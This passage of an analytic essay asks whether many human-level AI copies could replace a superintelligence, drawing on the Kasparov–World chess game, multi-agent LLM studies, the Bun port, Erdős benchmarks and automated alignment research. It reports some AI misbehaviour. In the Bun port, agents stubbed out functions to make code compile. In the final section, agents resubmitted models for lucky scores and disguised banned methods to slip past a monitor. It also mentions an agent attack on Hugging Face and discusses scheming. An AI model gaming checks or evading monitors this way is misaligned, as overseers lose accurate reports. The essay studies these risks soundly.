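On one occasion 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got as much as 10%. These votes did little harm because they were scattered. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, and thousands of people who pick different bad ones can't outvote a smaller group who agree on a good one. Bad moves are dangerous when many people choose the same one. At move 52 two advisers backed the same inferior move, and this was enough for it to beat the move agreed on by the people who had studied the position most closely. Marko and Haworth give the advisers credit because no two of them had agreed on a weak move that would have lost the game early. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would run this risk all the time.

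At moves 51, 52 and 58, someone on the team had already found the better move, but the team didn't vote for it. Better organization might have fixed that. Marko and Haworth list an official moderator for the bulletin board, a link between the board and the voters, and a vote that nobody can rig. The mistake at move 54 was probably harder to prevent. Analysts found only after the game that a queen move would have held the draw, and they needed more time and computing power than the voters had.

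Chess suits a large team better than most intellectual work. Each possible move leads to its own branch of replies, so different people can study different branches without talking much. One good reply is often enough to show that a move is bad, and anybody can check that reply on a board. A group trying to solve AI alignment would find it much harder to divide the problem or to agree that a proposed answer had failed.

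### How large a gap did the World close?

Chess organizations calculate Elo ratings from players' results, and the difference between two ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If the weaker player's rating is D points lower, their expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Kasparov's rating in July 1999 was 2851, the highest anyone had reached. Krush's rating peaked at 2502 in 2013, so she was at least 349 points behind him in 1999. Regan, an international master (the title below grandmaster), gave his own rating as 2405.

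| Weaker player | Points below Kasparov | Expected score per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An equal | 0 | 50% |
| A player rated 2651 | 200 | 24% |
| Krush at her best | 349 | 12% |
| Regan | 446 | 7% |
| A good amateur rated 1800 | 1,051 | 0.2% |

The World can't be rated from its results, because it played Kasparov once and lost. If it had played a long series of such games, drawing half and losing half, it would have scored 25%, which corresponds to a rating 191 points below Kasparov's. Playing as a team under these rules would then have added at least 158 points to Krush's strength and 255 to Regan's. If it had drawn only one game in ten and lost the rest, the gap would have been 512 points, and the team would have been weaker than Krush alone.

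The loss alone points towards the lower estimate. A player with a 12% expected score loses at least 76% of the time, while an equal opponent who draws half the games loses 25%, so losing is about three times as likely for the weaker player. But a player 350 points weaker than Kasparov would rarely hold him level for 53 moves, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. I can't safely reduce this evidence to a single number, but a gain of one or two hundred points over the advisers seems reasonable.

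The number of players accounts for only part of that gain. Ratings measure games in which players have a few minutes per move and work everything out in their heads. The World's analysts had most of a day, and could consult books, move the pieces around and run chess programs. One tournament player who took up chess by email found that opponents rated a thousand points below him, whom he could beat blindfold in person, were no longer easy to beat. An analyst who spends five hours on a move instead of three minutes is in much the same position as a mind running a hundred times faster. If slow play produced most of the gain, the game supports Yudkowsky's view that speed matters more than numbers, and AI copies that run fast would still have that advantage.

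### What Yudkowsky makes of it

Yudkowsky grants that the World Team played far better than its strongest members would have played alone. But Kasparov still won, even though Yudkowsky estimates that the 5,000 voters had about 10^18 synapses (connections between neurons) in total and Kasparov had about 10^14. Yudkowsky blames the way people communicate, since nobody on the team could study one feature of the position and then copy that understanding into a hundred other heads. AI systems probably could, and could also give every member the skill of the best one, so he expects them to gain more from adding members than people do.

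He later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's discussions, which weakens the evidence "substantially". Kasparov could see which replies his opponents feared, but they couldn't see his plans. He also had help from other grandmasters and the chess program Deep Junior.

The count of synapses is also misleading because most of the 5,000 voters were choosing from a short list of moves. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the advisers' recommendations, and that there were 10 to 20 regular, respected analysts. Kasparov suspected that even Krush was a front for a secret team of grandmasters. Krush and Regan deny it, and say that the strongest regular analysts on the bulletin board were two international masters, Regan and Antti Pihlajasalo of Finland. Khalifman and another leading member of his chess school were away in Las Vegas for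 part of the game. Still, several grandmasters did contribute, and without them the World might have lost much sooner.

So the game mostly tested a dozen or two strong players, with useful suggestions from a crowd, against one stronger player with a few helpers. Thousands of people never really worked on it, so it is poor evidence either way about whether thousands of weaker players can together match a stronger one. Comparing it with Karpov's easy win doesn't answer the question either, because the organizers changed the advisers, the discussion and the pace of play all at once.

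### Groups in controlled studies

Experiments on small groups are better controlled but involve easier problems. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarizes several, none of them on chess teams. Shaw (1932) gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups did much better on the problems that somebody could solve, mainly because they succeeded more often. Nobody solved the last two problems, alone or in a group. In the group discussions, the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it, and most of the rejected suggestions were wrong.

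In Taylor and Faust's (1952) version of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. When Gordon (1924) averaged people's estimates of an object's weight, the averages of larger groups were more accurate, as one would expect when random errors cancel. Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups a range of tasks, including checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and this depended more on how well the members worked together than on their average or highest intelligence.

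These studies mostly compare groups with individuals of similar ability, but a pivotal act might require a group to match somebody better than any of its members. Shaw's two unsolved problems come closest to that case, and on those the groups' advantage disappeared. Two puzzles from 1932 are very little evidence, but the result fits a simple account in which extra people make it more likely that somebody has an idea some members could have had alone, and that somebody notices mistakes.

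### Science as a larger crowd

Like the commenter in the reading group on Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky thinks that scientific progress hasn't kept pace with the number of scientists. It seems to him that science changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although far more people did research in the later period. He concludes that an extra decade is worth much more than extra researchers, but admits that he is judging most fields from a distance.

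The implications for AI copies depend on the cause. Harder problems, or discoveries that have to wait for earlier ones, would also hold back a million copies running at human speed. But he suspects the main causes are human. Older scientists may resist new ideas until they retire, and committees may fund the wrong people. He also suggests that an organization has room for only a few "heroes", and that other talented people stop trying once there is no status left to win. AI copies might avoid all of these problems, and they wouldn't need sleep or twenty years of schooling.

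He also uses laboratories' working hours to judge how often equipment limits research. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so he argues that laboratories that close at night must be limited more by their researchers' thinking. Because most laboratories do close, he infers that faster thinkers would speed up most fields. This overstates the case a little, since a biologist can go home while cells grow, and a researcher who never slept would still have to wait for them. Faster thinkers would help at once in mathematics, where hardly anything else limits progress, but doubling everyone's speed in particle physics would mostly leave more people waiting for the accelerator.

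### Have humans crossed the last threshold?

The case that many human-level AIs could substitute for a superintelligence would be much stronger if human-level minds could understand anything that can be understood. Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) contains a "General Intelligence Theorem" to that effect, so its future has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences. If the theorem were true, a human-level AI could eventually find any idea it needed, and enough copies with enough time could finish any project that physics allows.

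Yudkowsky traces the idea to the computer science result that any machine able to imitate a universal computer can carry out any computation. A person with unlimited paper and patience could, in principle, imitate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. But Yudkowsky points out that the person still wouldn't understand what the imitated von Neumann understood. Some people probably can't learn linear algebra however long they study, and imitating a von Neumann who understands it wouldn't teach it to them. An immortal mouse could also imitate a universal computer, so that ability can't be what makes a mind general.

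He also points out that humans can't rewrite their own source code to create new ways of representing a problem. If there is a threshold beyond which a mind can quickly form the right concepts for almost anything, he thinks we are below it. He accepts that humans may have crossed some important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them.

Communication may be another such threshold. Once people could accumulate knowledge through speech and writing, later improvements in communication might have added much less. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press seems to have brought gains well beyond those of writing, and that people may be only 1% of the way past this threshold. His doubt helps the case for copies, because minds that could pass whole skills and thoughts to one another might gain a great deal even if none of them was smarter than a person.

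He concedes that human-level abstraction seems to be enough for every future technology we can currently imagine, but he doesn't consider this strong evidence, because people can't list technologies they can't conceive of. The concession matters more for a pivotal act than he allows, because a project needs only one act that works and can choose from those that humans have already described, such as scanning a brain. The copies could still get stuck on some detail that needs a new concept.

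Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy* goes further and argues that human-level minds, organized well and with varied specialties, would probably do as well as any single superhuman mind. Its main example comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who discovered that he and the mathematician John Tukey counted in their heads in completely different ways. A habit of thought makes some discoveries easy and others hard, so a varied population finds things that no single member would. The essay also claims that evolution, given the resources for two brains, usually produces two small ones instead of one big one. But food and the birth canal limit the size of evolved brains, so this is little evidence about data centres. The argument from variety is better, but it requires minds that differ, and copies of one AI model start out the same.

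## Teams of AI copies on shared tasks, 2025–2026

Copies of one AI model would have had little of the World Team's trouble communicating, because they start with the same knowledge and an operator can brief them all in seconds. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among a thousand of them may only confirm a shared error.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Survey statisticians know this problem from interviewing several people in one household, who tell them less than the same number of strangers would. Leslie Kish published the standard correction in 1965. Suppose that N copies each estimate some quantity, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If the errors were unrelated, averaging the estimates would divide the variance of the error by N. Correlated errors have a common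 part that averaging can't remove, so the variance shrinks only by the smaller factor

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

This is the effective number of copies, meaning how many fully independent attempts the group is equivalent to. As N grows, it approaches a limit of 1/r.

| Copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
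| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent ones and a million are worth about ten.

The formula applies when nobody can tell which copy is right, so the group has to average or vote. When someone can easily check an answer, one success is enough and the failures do no harm. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If each copy succeeds once in a thousand tries, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of producing a right answer, and five thousand have a 99% chance.

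That calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. If a model tries each problem in a large collection once and solves 1% of them, it might have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case a thousand tries at each would solve practically all of them. Or it might always solve the same 1% and never the rest, in which case a thousand tries would achieve no more than one. A single try at each problem can't distinguish these cases, and the value of having a million copies depends largely on which is closer to the truth.

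### Copies that confer

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much independent opinion survives when copies of a language model discuss their answers. The title refers to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. Kish's formula treats r as fixed, but in practice it might change with the size of the team, so they let it follow a power law, r = cN^(−β). Substituting this into the formula gives the share of the team that counts as independent:

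N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The parameter c sets the general level of correlation, and β sets how quickly correlation falls as the team grows. When β is 0, correlation is the same in a team of three as in a team of thirty, and the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective number grows roughly as N^β/c, so at a β of 0.25 the team must become sixteen times larger to double it. Only when β is 1 or more does the effective number keep growing in proportion to team size.

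Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in teams of up to thirty. The teams answered difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond) and arithmetic word problems with free-form numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the other agents' answers before revising. In one control it reread only its own answer, and in a placebo control it read answers to unrelated questions.

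β was near zero in every debate. The ceiling was about 1.2 effective agents on both multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on the word problems, so thirty debaters gave barely more variety than one. On MMLU-Hard, debate had little variety to remove because the agents' agreement was already about 0.97 before it began. On the word problems, debate raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78. Agents that didn't read each other's answers did better on that set, with β around 0.25 and about six effective agents out of thirty. If the same curve held for a million copies, which nobody has tested, they would amount to between 70 and 100 effective agents.

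Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the ceiling by conformity. In their model, each time an agent outside the majority reads a majority answer, it has a fixed chance of switching, so disagreement shrinks by a constant factor with each answer read. Reading four colleagues once should then have the same effect as reading one colleague four times, and their measurements closely matched this prediction. Switching did help individual agents on the word problems, where changes from wrong to right exceeded changes from right to wrong by about 8 percentage points. But the teams did no better than controls in which agents saw no useful answers from anyone else. Looking at a question again raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and debate came within 3 points of plain self-correction. Much of the gain credited to debate seems to come from looking at the question a second time.

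These ceilings are less alarming than they sound, because the main measure counts how many different answers a team gives. A four-choice question allows at most four, however independent the agents are, and thirty agents who all give the right answer score one. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how correlated the agents' correctness was, which matters more for voting. By that measure, β was near zero on the word problems in every condition, so keeping the agents apart made their wrong answers more varied without making their votes much more independent. The models were mostly small and the questions short, and a larger model working for days on an open-ended problem might vary more.

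The only change that lifted the ceiling was mixing equal numbers of different models (Qwen, Llama and Ministral). This is consistent with Kish's formula, under which M models with entirely unrelated errors would raise the ceiling from 1/r to M/r, so three models would triple it. The real gain would be smaller because developers train their models on much of the same text. It also depends on the number of different models, which is small, and hardly at all on the number of copies.

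### Dividing the work

Voting on an answer is a poor way to use a team if its members could each do a different part of the job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on longer tasks, in which an agent has to use tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In addition to a single agent they tried four kinds of team:

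- Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralized teams had a coordinator that handed out subtasks and checked the results.
- Decentralized teams debated until they reached agreement.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let members talk to each other.

All of them had the same total budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

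| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
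| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over everything, teams were 0.3% worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to see why the results differed so much. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Their messages used up tokens that the single agent would have spent on thinking. In the financial task, a single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, and had too little room left to analyze them in depth. In a centralized team, different agents covered regulatory news, filings and operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The two tasks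 scored almost the same on the paper's scale of complexity, so the results depended on whether the work could be divided, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They consider this their most robust finding, but it is better at predicting when a team won't help than when it will. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent was well below the threshold, and teams still gained almost nothing. They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. Those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, and the effect on results was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent.

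The −70% result does not settle how well large numbers of copies would perform. The teams shared a fixed budget, so each extra agent left less thinking for the others, whereas the operators of a million copies would presumably spend a million times as much as they would on one. The independent teams also did not vote on their answers or check them, so they missed the main benefit of repeated attempts. The teams were small, with at most four agents in the main experiments and nine in a side test. In the side test, Google's weaker model did best with seven agents, and its stronger model gained less from additional agents after five.

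Kim and colleagues also tested thirteen mixed-model teams on the web-browsing task. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points above them. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing models can make errors less alike, but it also brings in weaker members, and on this task the harm from weaker members was mostly larger than the benefit of more varied errors.

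### The cost of coordination

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. AI copies don't need training, but they still have to communicate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how communication overhead grows with team size. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight small web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using the same instructions, roles and model throughout.

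Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to around eight and rose after that. For six of the eight applications the lowest value came at six or eight agents, and for the other two it was very close to eight. Wu and colleagues call this the efficient range, but tokens per agent is an odd thing to minimize. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent built the online shop with the fewest tokens. A team of eight may have been faster or produced a better shop, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare speed or quality across team sizes. The study does show that total token use eventually grows faster than team size.

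If every agent can talk to every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, which is 28 for eight agents, 496 for thirty-two and about half a trillion for a million. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a central coordinator that deals with each specialist separately, so that the number of links grows only in proportion to the team. On five applications, their design completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary coding agent Claude Code, but it took a third longer and used about the same number of tokens. This is no clear advantage, and the test did not show whether one coordinator could manage a million specialists. A hierarchy in which each coordinator handles ten others would need six levels, and details would get lost on the way up.

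None of these studies used more than 32 agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so groups much larger than 32 can evidently pursue a common aim, though the attack doesn't show how efficiently they do it.

### Sixty-four copies rewrite a program

The most impressive parallel work so far is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers must release memory by hand, and forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, had caused a long series of crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that copies of Anthropic's model Claude converted all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have taken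 about a year. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

He ran about fifty workflows over that time, up to four at once with sixteen copies in each, so at most about 64 copies were working together. Before they started, he spent three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for all the copies. Other copies listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. One copy translated each file, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

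Commits on the first day added nearly 800,000 lines of code, none of which worked, and the other ten days went into making it work. Once the copies had untangled the dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which they divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests, about a hundred files at a time. The tests also crashed the machine several times, and one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

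Some of the trouble came from having many identical workers. Two minutes into the full translation, one copy set aside everyone's unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third ran a command that discards them. Later, when Sumner told the copies to get everything to compile, they started replacing the broken functions with empty placeholders. On a team of human programmers, someone would probably have asked what he meant. But he could correct all the copies by editing their instructions once, and the placeholders stopped within a few hours.

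The Bun port is weak evidence that copies can replace better minds, because almost none of the work needed new ideas. Sumner had settled Bun's design years before, and the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do. The team also had an unusually good way to check the result, since the existing tests contain more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. The bottleneck was labor, and Sumner says the team would never have attempted the port without AI.

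It is harder to tell whether the number of copies or their speed contributed more. Sixty-four copies working day and night for eleven days would put in about 17,000 hours, nearly three times what three engineers work in a year, so copies working at human speed could in principle have done the job. But at the peak the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or twenty each, which no programmer can sustain. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the eleven days, read much of the output and fixed the process when it went wrong, so the result is partly his work.

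The copies made mistakes that their reviewers didn't catch, even though two reviewers from the same model had looked at every line. Sumner lists 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's assert command always carries out the instruction inside it, but the Rust version the copies used drops that instruction from the finished product. One would expect reviewers with correlated errors to miss such mistakes, although human reviewers might well have missed them too.

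Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using an unreleased Anthropic model. His estimate of a year for three engineers is therefore a guess by someone with an interest in the result. The port itself is real. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

### Open problems in mathematics

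Mathematics offers a better test of whether more attempts can produce ideas. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns his selection into 68 statements for AI models to prove or disprove. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

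Automatic checking makes large numbers of attempts useful, because a computer can reject a million bad Lean proofs without anybody reading them. Adamczewski and Bloom compare their benchmark with First Proof, a project in which AI systems submit proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one. At that rate, reviewing a million attempts at a single problem would keep every mathematician in the world busy for a very long time.

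Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied the agent's setup. That brought the total to five problems, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The results across all attempts were as follows.

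| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Most of the others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved two of the problems every time, three some of the time, and the others never, so its chance of success evidently varied widely between problems. Its 172 failures in a row on the unsolved problems imply that its average chance on them, under these conditions, was probably below 2% per attempt. It could have had a 1% chance on each, in which case a few hundred more attempts per problem would solve most of them, or no chance at all on nearly all of them. Two to five attempts per problem are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

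The costs suggest that longer attempts mattered at least as much as more attempts in raising the number of solved problems from two to five. All four solutions to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so on the benchmark's budget Astra would have had to stop before finishing any of them. A lucky run might still have come in under the limit, since the cost of solving problem 74 varied almost sixfold. Longer attempts are closer to giving one copy more time than to adding copies, although Astra could also delegate parts of the work to other agents during an attempt.

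An older, smaller comparison seems closer to showing the effect of repetition alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems with known answers. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight, so the second run raised the total by a third. The overlap of four suggests a third run would have added less. The comparison isn't quite clean, because one run used the ordinary web application and the other used Epoch AI's own setup.

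The weaker models' results are a hint that model quality matters more than the number of copies. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed. If those models had had an even chance at each problem, all eight attempts would fail only once in 256 times. Their chances were probably much lower than even, though one of them might still have succeeded given a thousand attempts.

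Part of the gap may come from translating proofs into Lean, since a model could find a correct argument and then run out of money before finishing the translation. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took up 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mostly because nobody had yet put an important earlier result into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. Translating a finished argument is mostly labor, which copies are good at.

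Some of the problems that Astra failed to solve in September were solved soon after. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, complain that such announcements usually report the successes and leave out the failures and cost. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the solutions came from a better model or from a similar one given far more attempts.

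## Solving AI alignment with thousands of AI researchers

The best-known plan for surviving superintelligence with the help of human-level AI is to have a great many copies do alignment research, so that they solve the problem before anyone builds a system smarter than they are. Failed attempts at an Erdős problem waste only money because a computer rejects every bad proof, but alignment has no such checker.

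### From Superalignment to automated researchers

OpenAI announced a version of this plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike discusses the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. The Decoder's *Superalignment* quotes OpenAI's phrase for the later stages, "iteratively align superintelligence", meaning that each generation of AI researchers would align a somewhat more capable one.

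The team lasted ten months. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, OpenAI disbanded it after mass resignations, and Leike accused the company of giving it far too few resources. In 2026, Anthropic published several experiments on the same idea. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that retrains models to fix failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and report that the agents did better than human researchers. They say the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether language models could help align themselves, so that alignment keeps up with their rapid improvement.

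*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a critical paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest account of how the plan would run. It describes a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many instances of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1 and produce a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps align Agent N+2. At first, people choose the targets and judge the results. Later, the agents invent the methods and write most of the assessment, and people act more like a research funder. The plan works only if the first agent isn't scheming and each increase in capability is small enough for the previous agent to handle.

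A method that reliably aligned superintelligence would be pivotal by Yudkowsky's standard, since it would make most of the otherwise catastrophic outcomes safe. But a rival that thought the method too slow or too expensive could still build an unaligned system. Either the method must be fast and cheap enough for everyone to adopt, or the leading project must have time to build an aligned superintelligence first.

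The plan also assumes that the limit on AI quality is temporary, since there would be no superintelligence to align if AI never rose above human level. The copies' job is to find an alignment method, and good reasons to trust it, while they are still no smarter than people.

### How much of the work divides

Copies could divide much of alignment research among themselves. For example, a developer might want to train a small model in two hundred different ways, run a thousand behavioural tests on each version and read the transcripts. With enough chips, copies could do this work in parallel.

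Other steps are harder to divide among many researchers, because one good idea could help more than ten thousand experiments. These steps include deciding what would count as evidence that a system isn't scheming when it may be able to tell that it is being tested, and whether results from a weak model apply at all to a strong one.

People then have to check the results, and their hours are the scarcest input. A thousand qualified people who did nothing but check for two years, roughly the lead that Yudkowsky allows the first project, would put in about four million hours. A thousand copies working around the clock at human speed would produce 17.5 million hours of research, leaving the checkers about fourteen minutes for each hour of it. With a million copies, they would have less than a second. They wouldn't need to read everything if the research ended in something short that they could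 verify by itself, like a proof. Whether alignment research can end that way is a large part of the dispute about the plan.

### Ten failures and a leaderboard

In August 2026, an experiment at Anthropic tested the part of alignment research that is easiest to divide up. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour for which researchers had already built public tests.

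| Failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false |
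| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model that showed the failure. In each round, a copy read the survey and a shared forum, picked a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code to make sure the method used no test data and no answers from a stronger model. The copy then trained the small model for about half an hour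 on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a leaderboard.

The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%. A method gets zero overall if its score on any benchmark doesn't improve. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic word problems or following instructions.

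Scores rose on all ten failures, and on each one the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger and under Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to raise, the improvement did not carry over, so the gains depended partly on the human decision to use several different ones.

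### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas, all of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

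The people couldn't see a score and try again, whereas the agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which is unsurprising because a poor result on one benchmark can reduce the whole score to zero. Choosing the best of 150 noisy results also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the top score would be too high by about two and a half standard deviations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas.

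In a second test, which is more informative about insight, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems, though they note that the agents in both groups had read the same human literature. Another possible explanation is that the starting idea matters little when an agent can easily test a hundred variations on it.

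The agents weren't inventive. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature, and on power seeking 95% used one standard family of techniques. Two further runs accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. Under Petri, the resulting method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the one for sycophancy did worse. These results suggest that labor was the bottleneck. The agents' labor cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour.

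Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which is fairly harmless. In eight, it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods they report came from cheating, but the 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught, and the same model that did the research also confirmed the cases. The Bun port showed that reviewers are weak protection when they share the researchers' blind spots.

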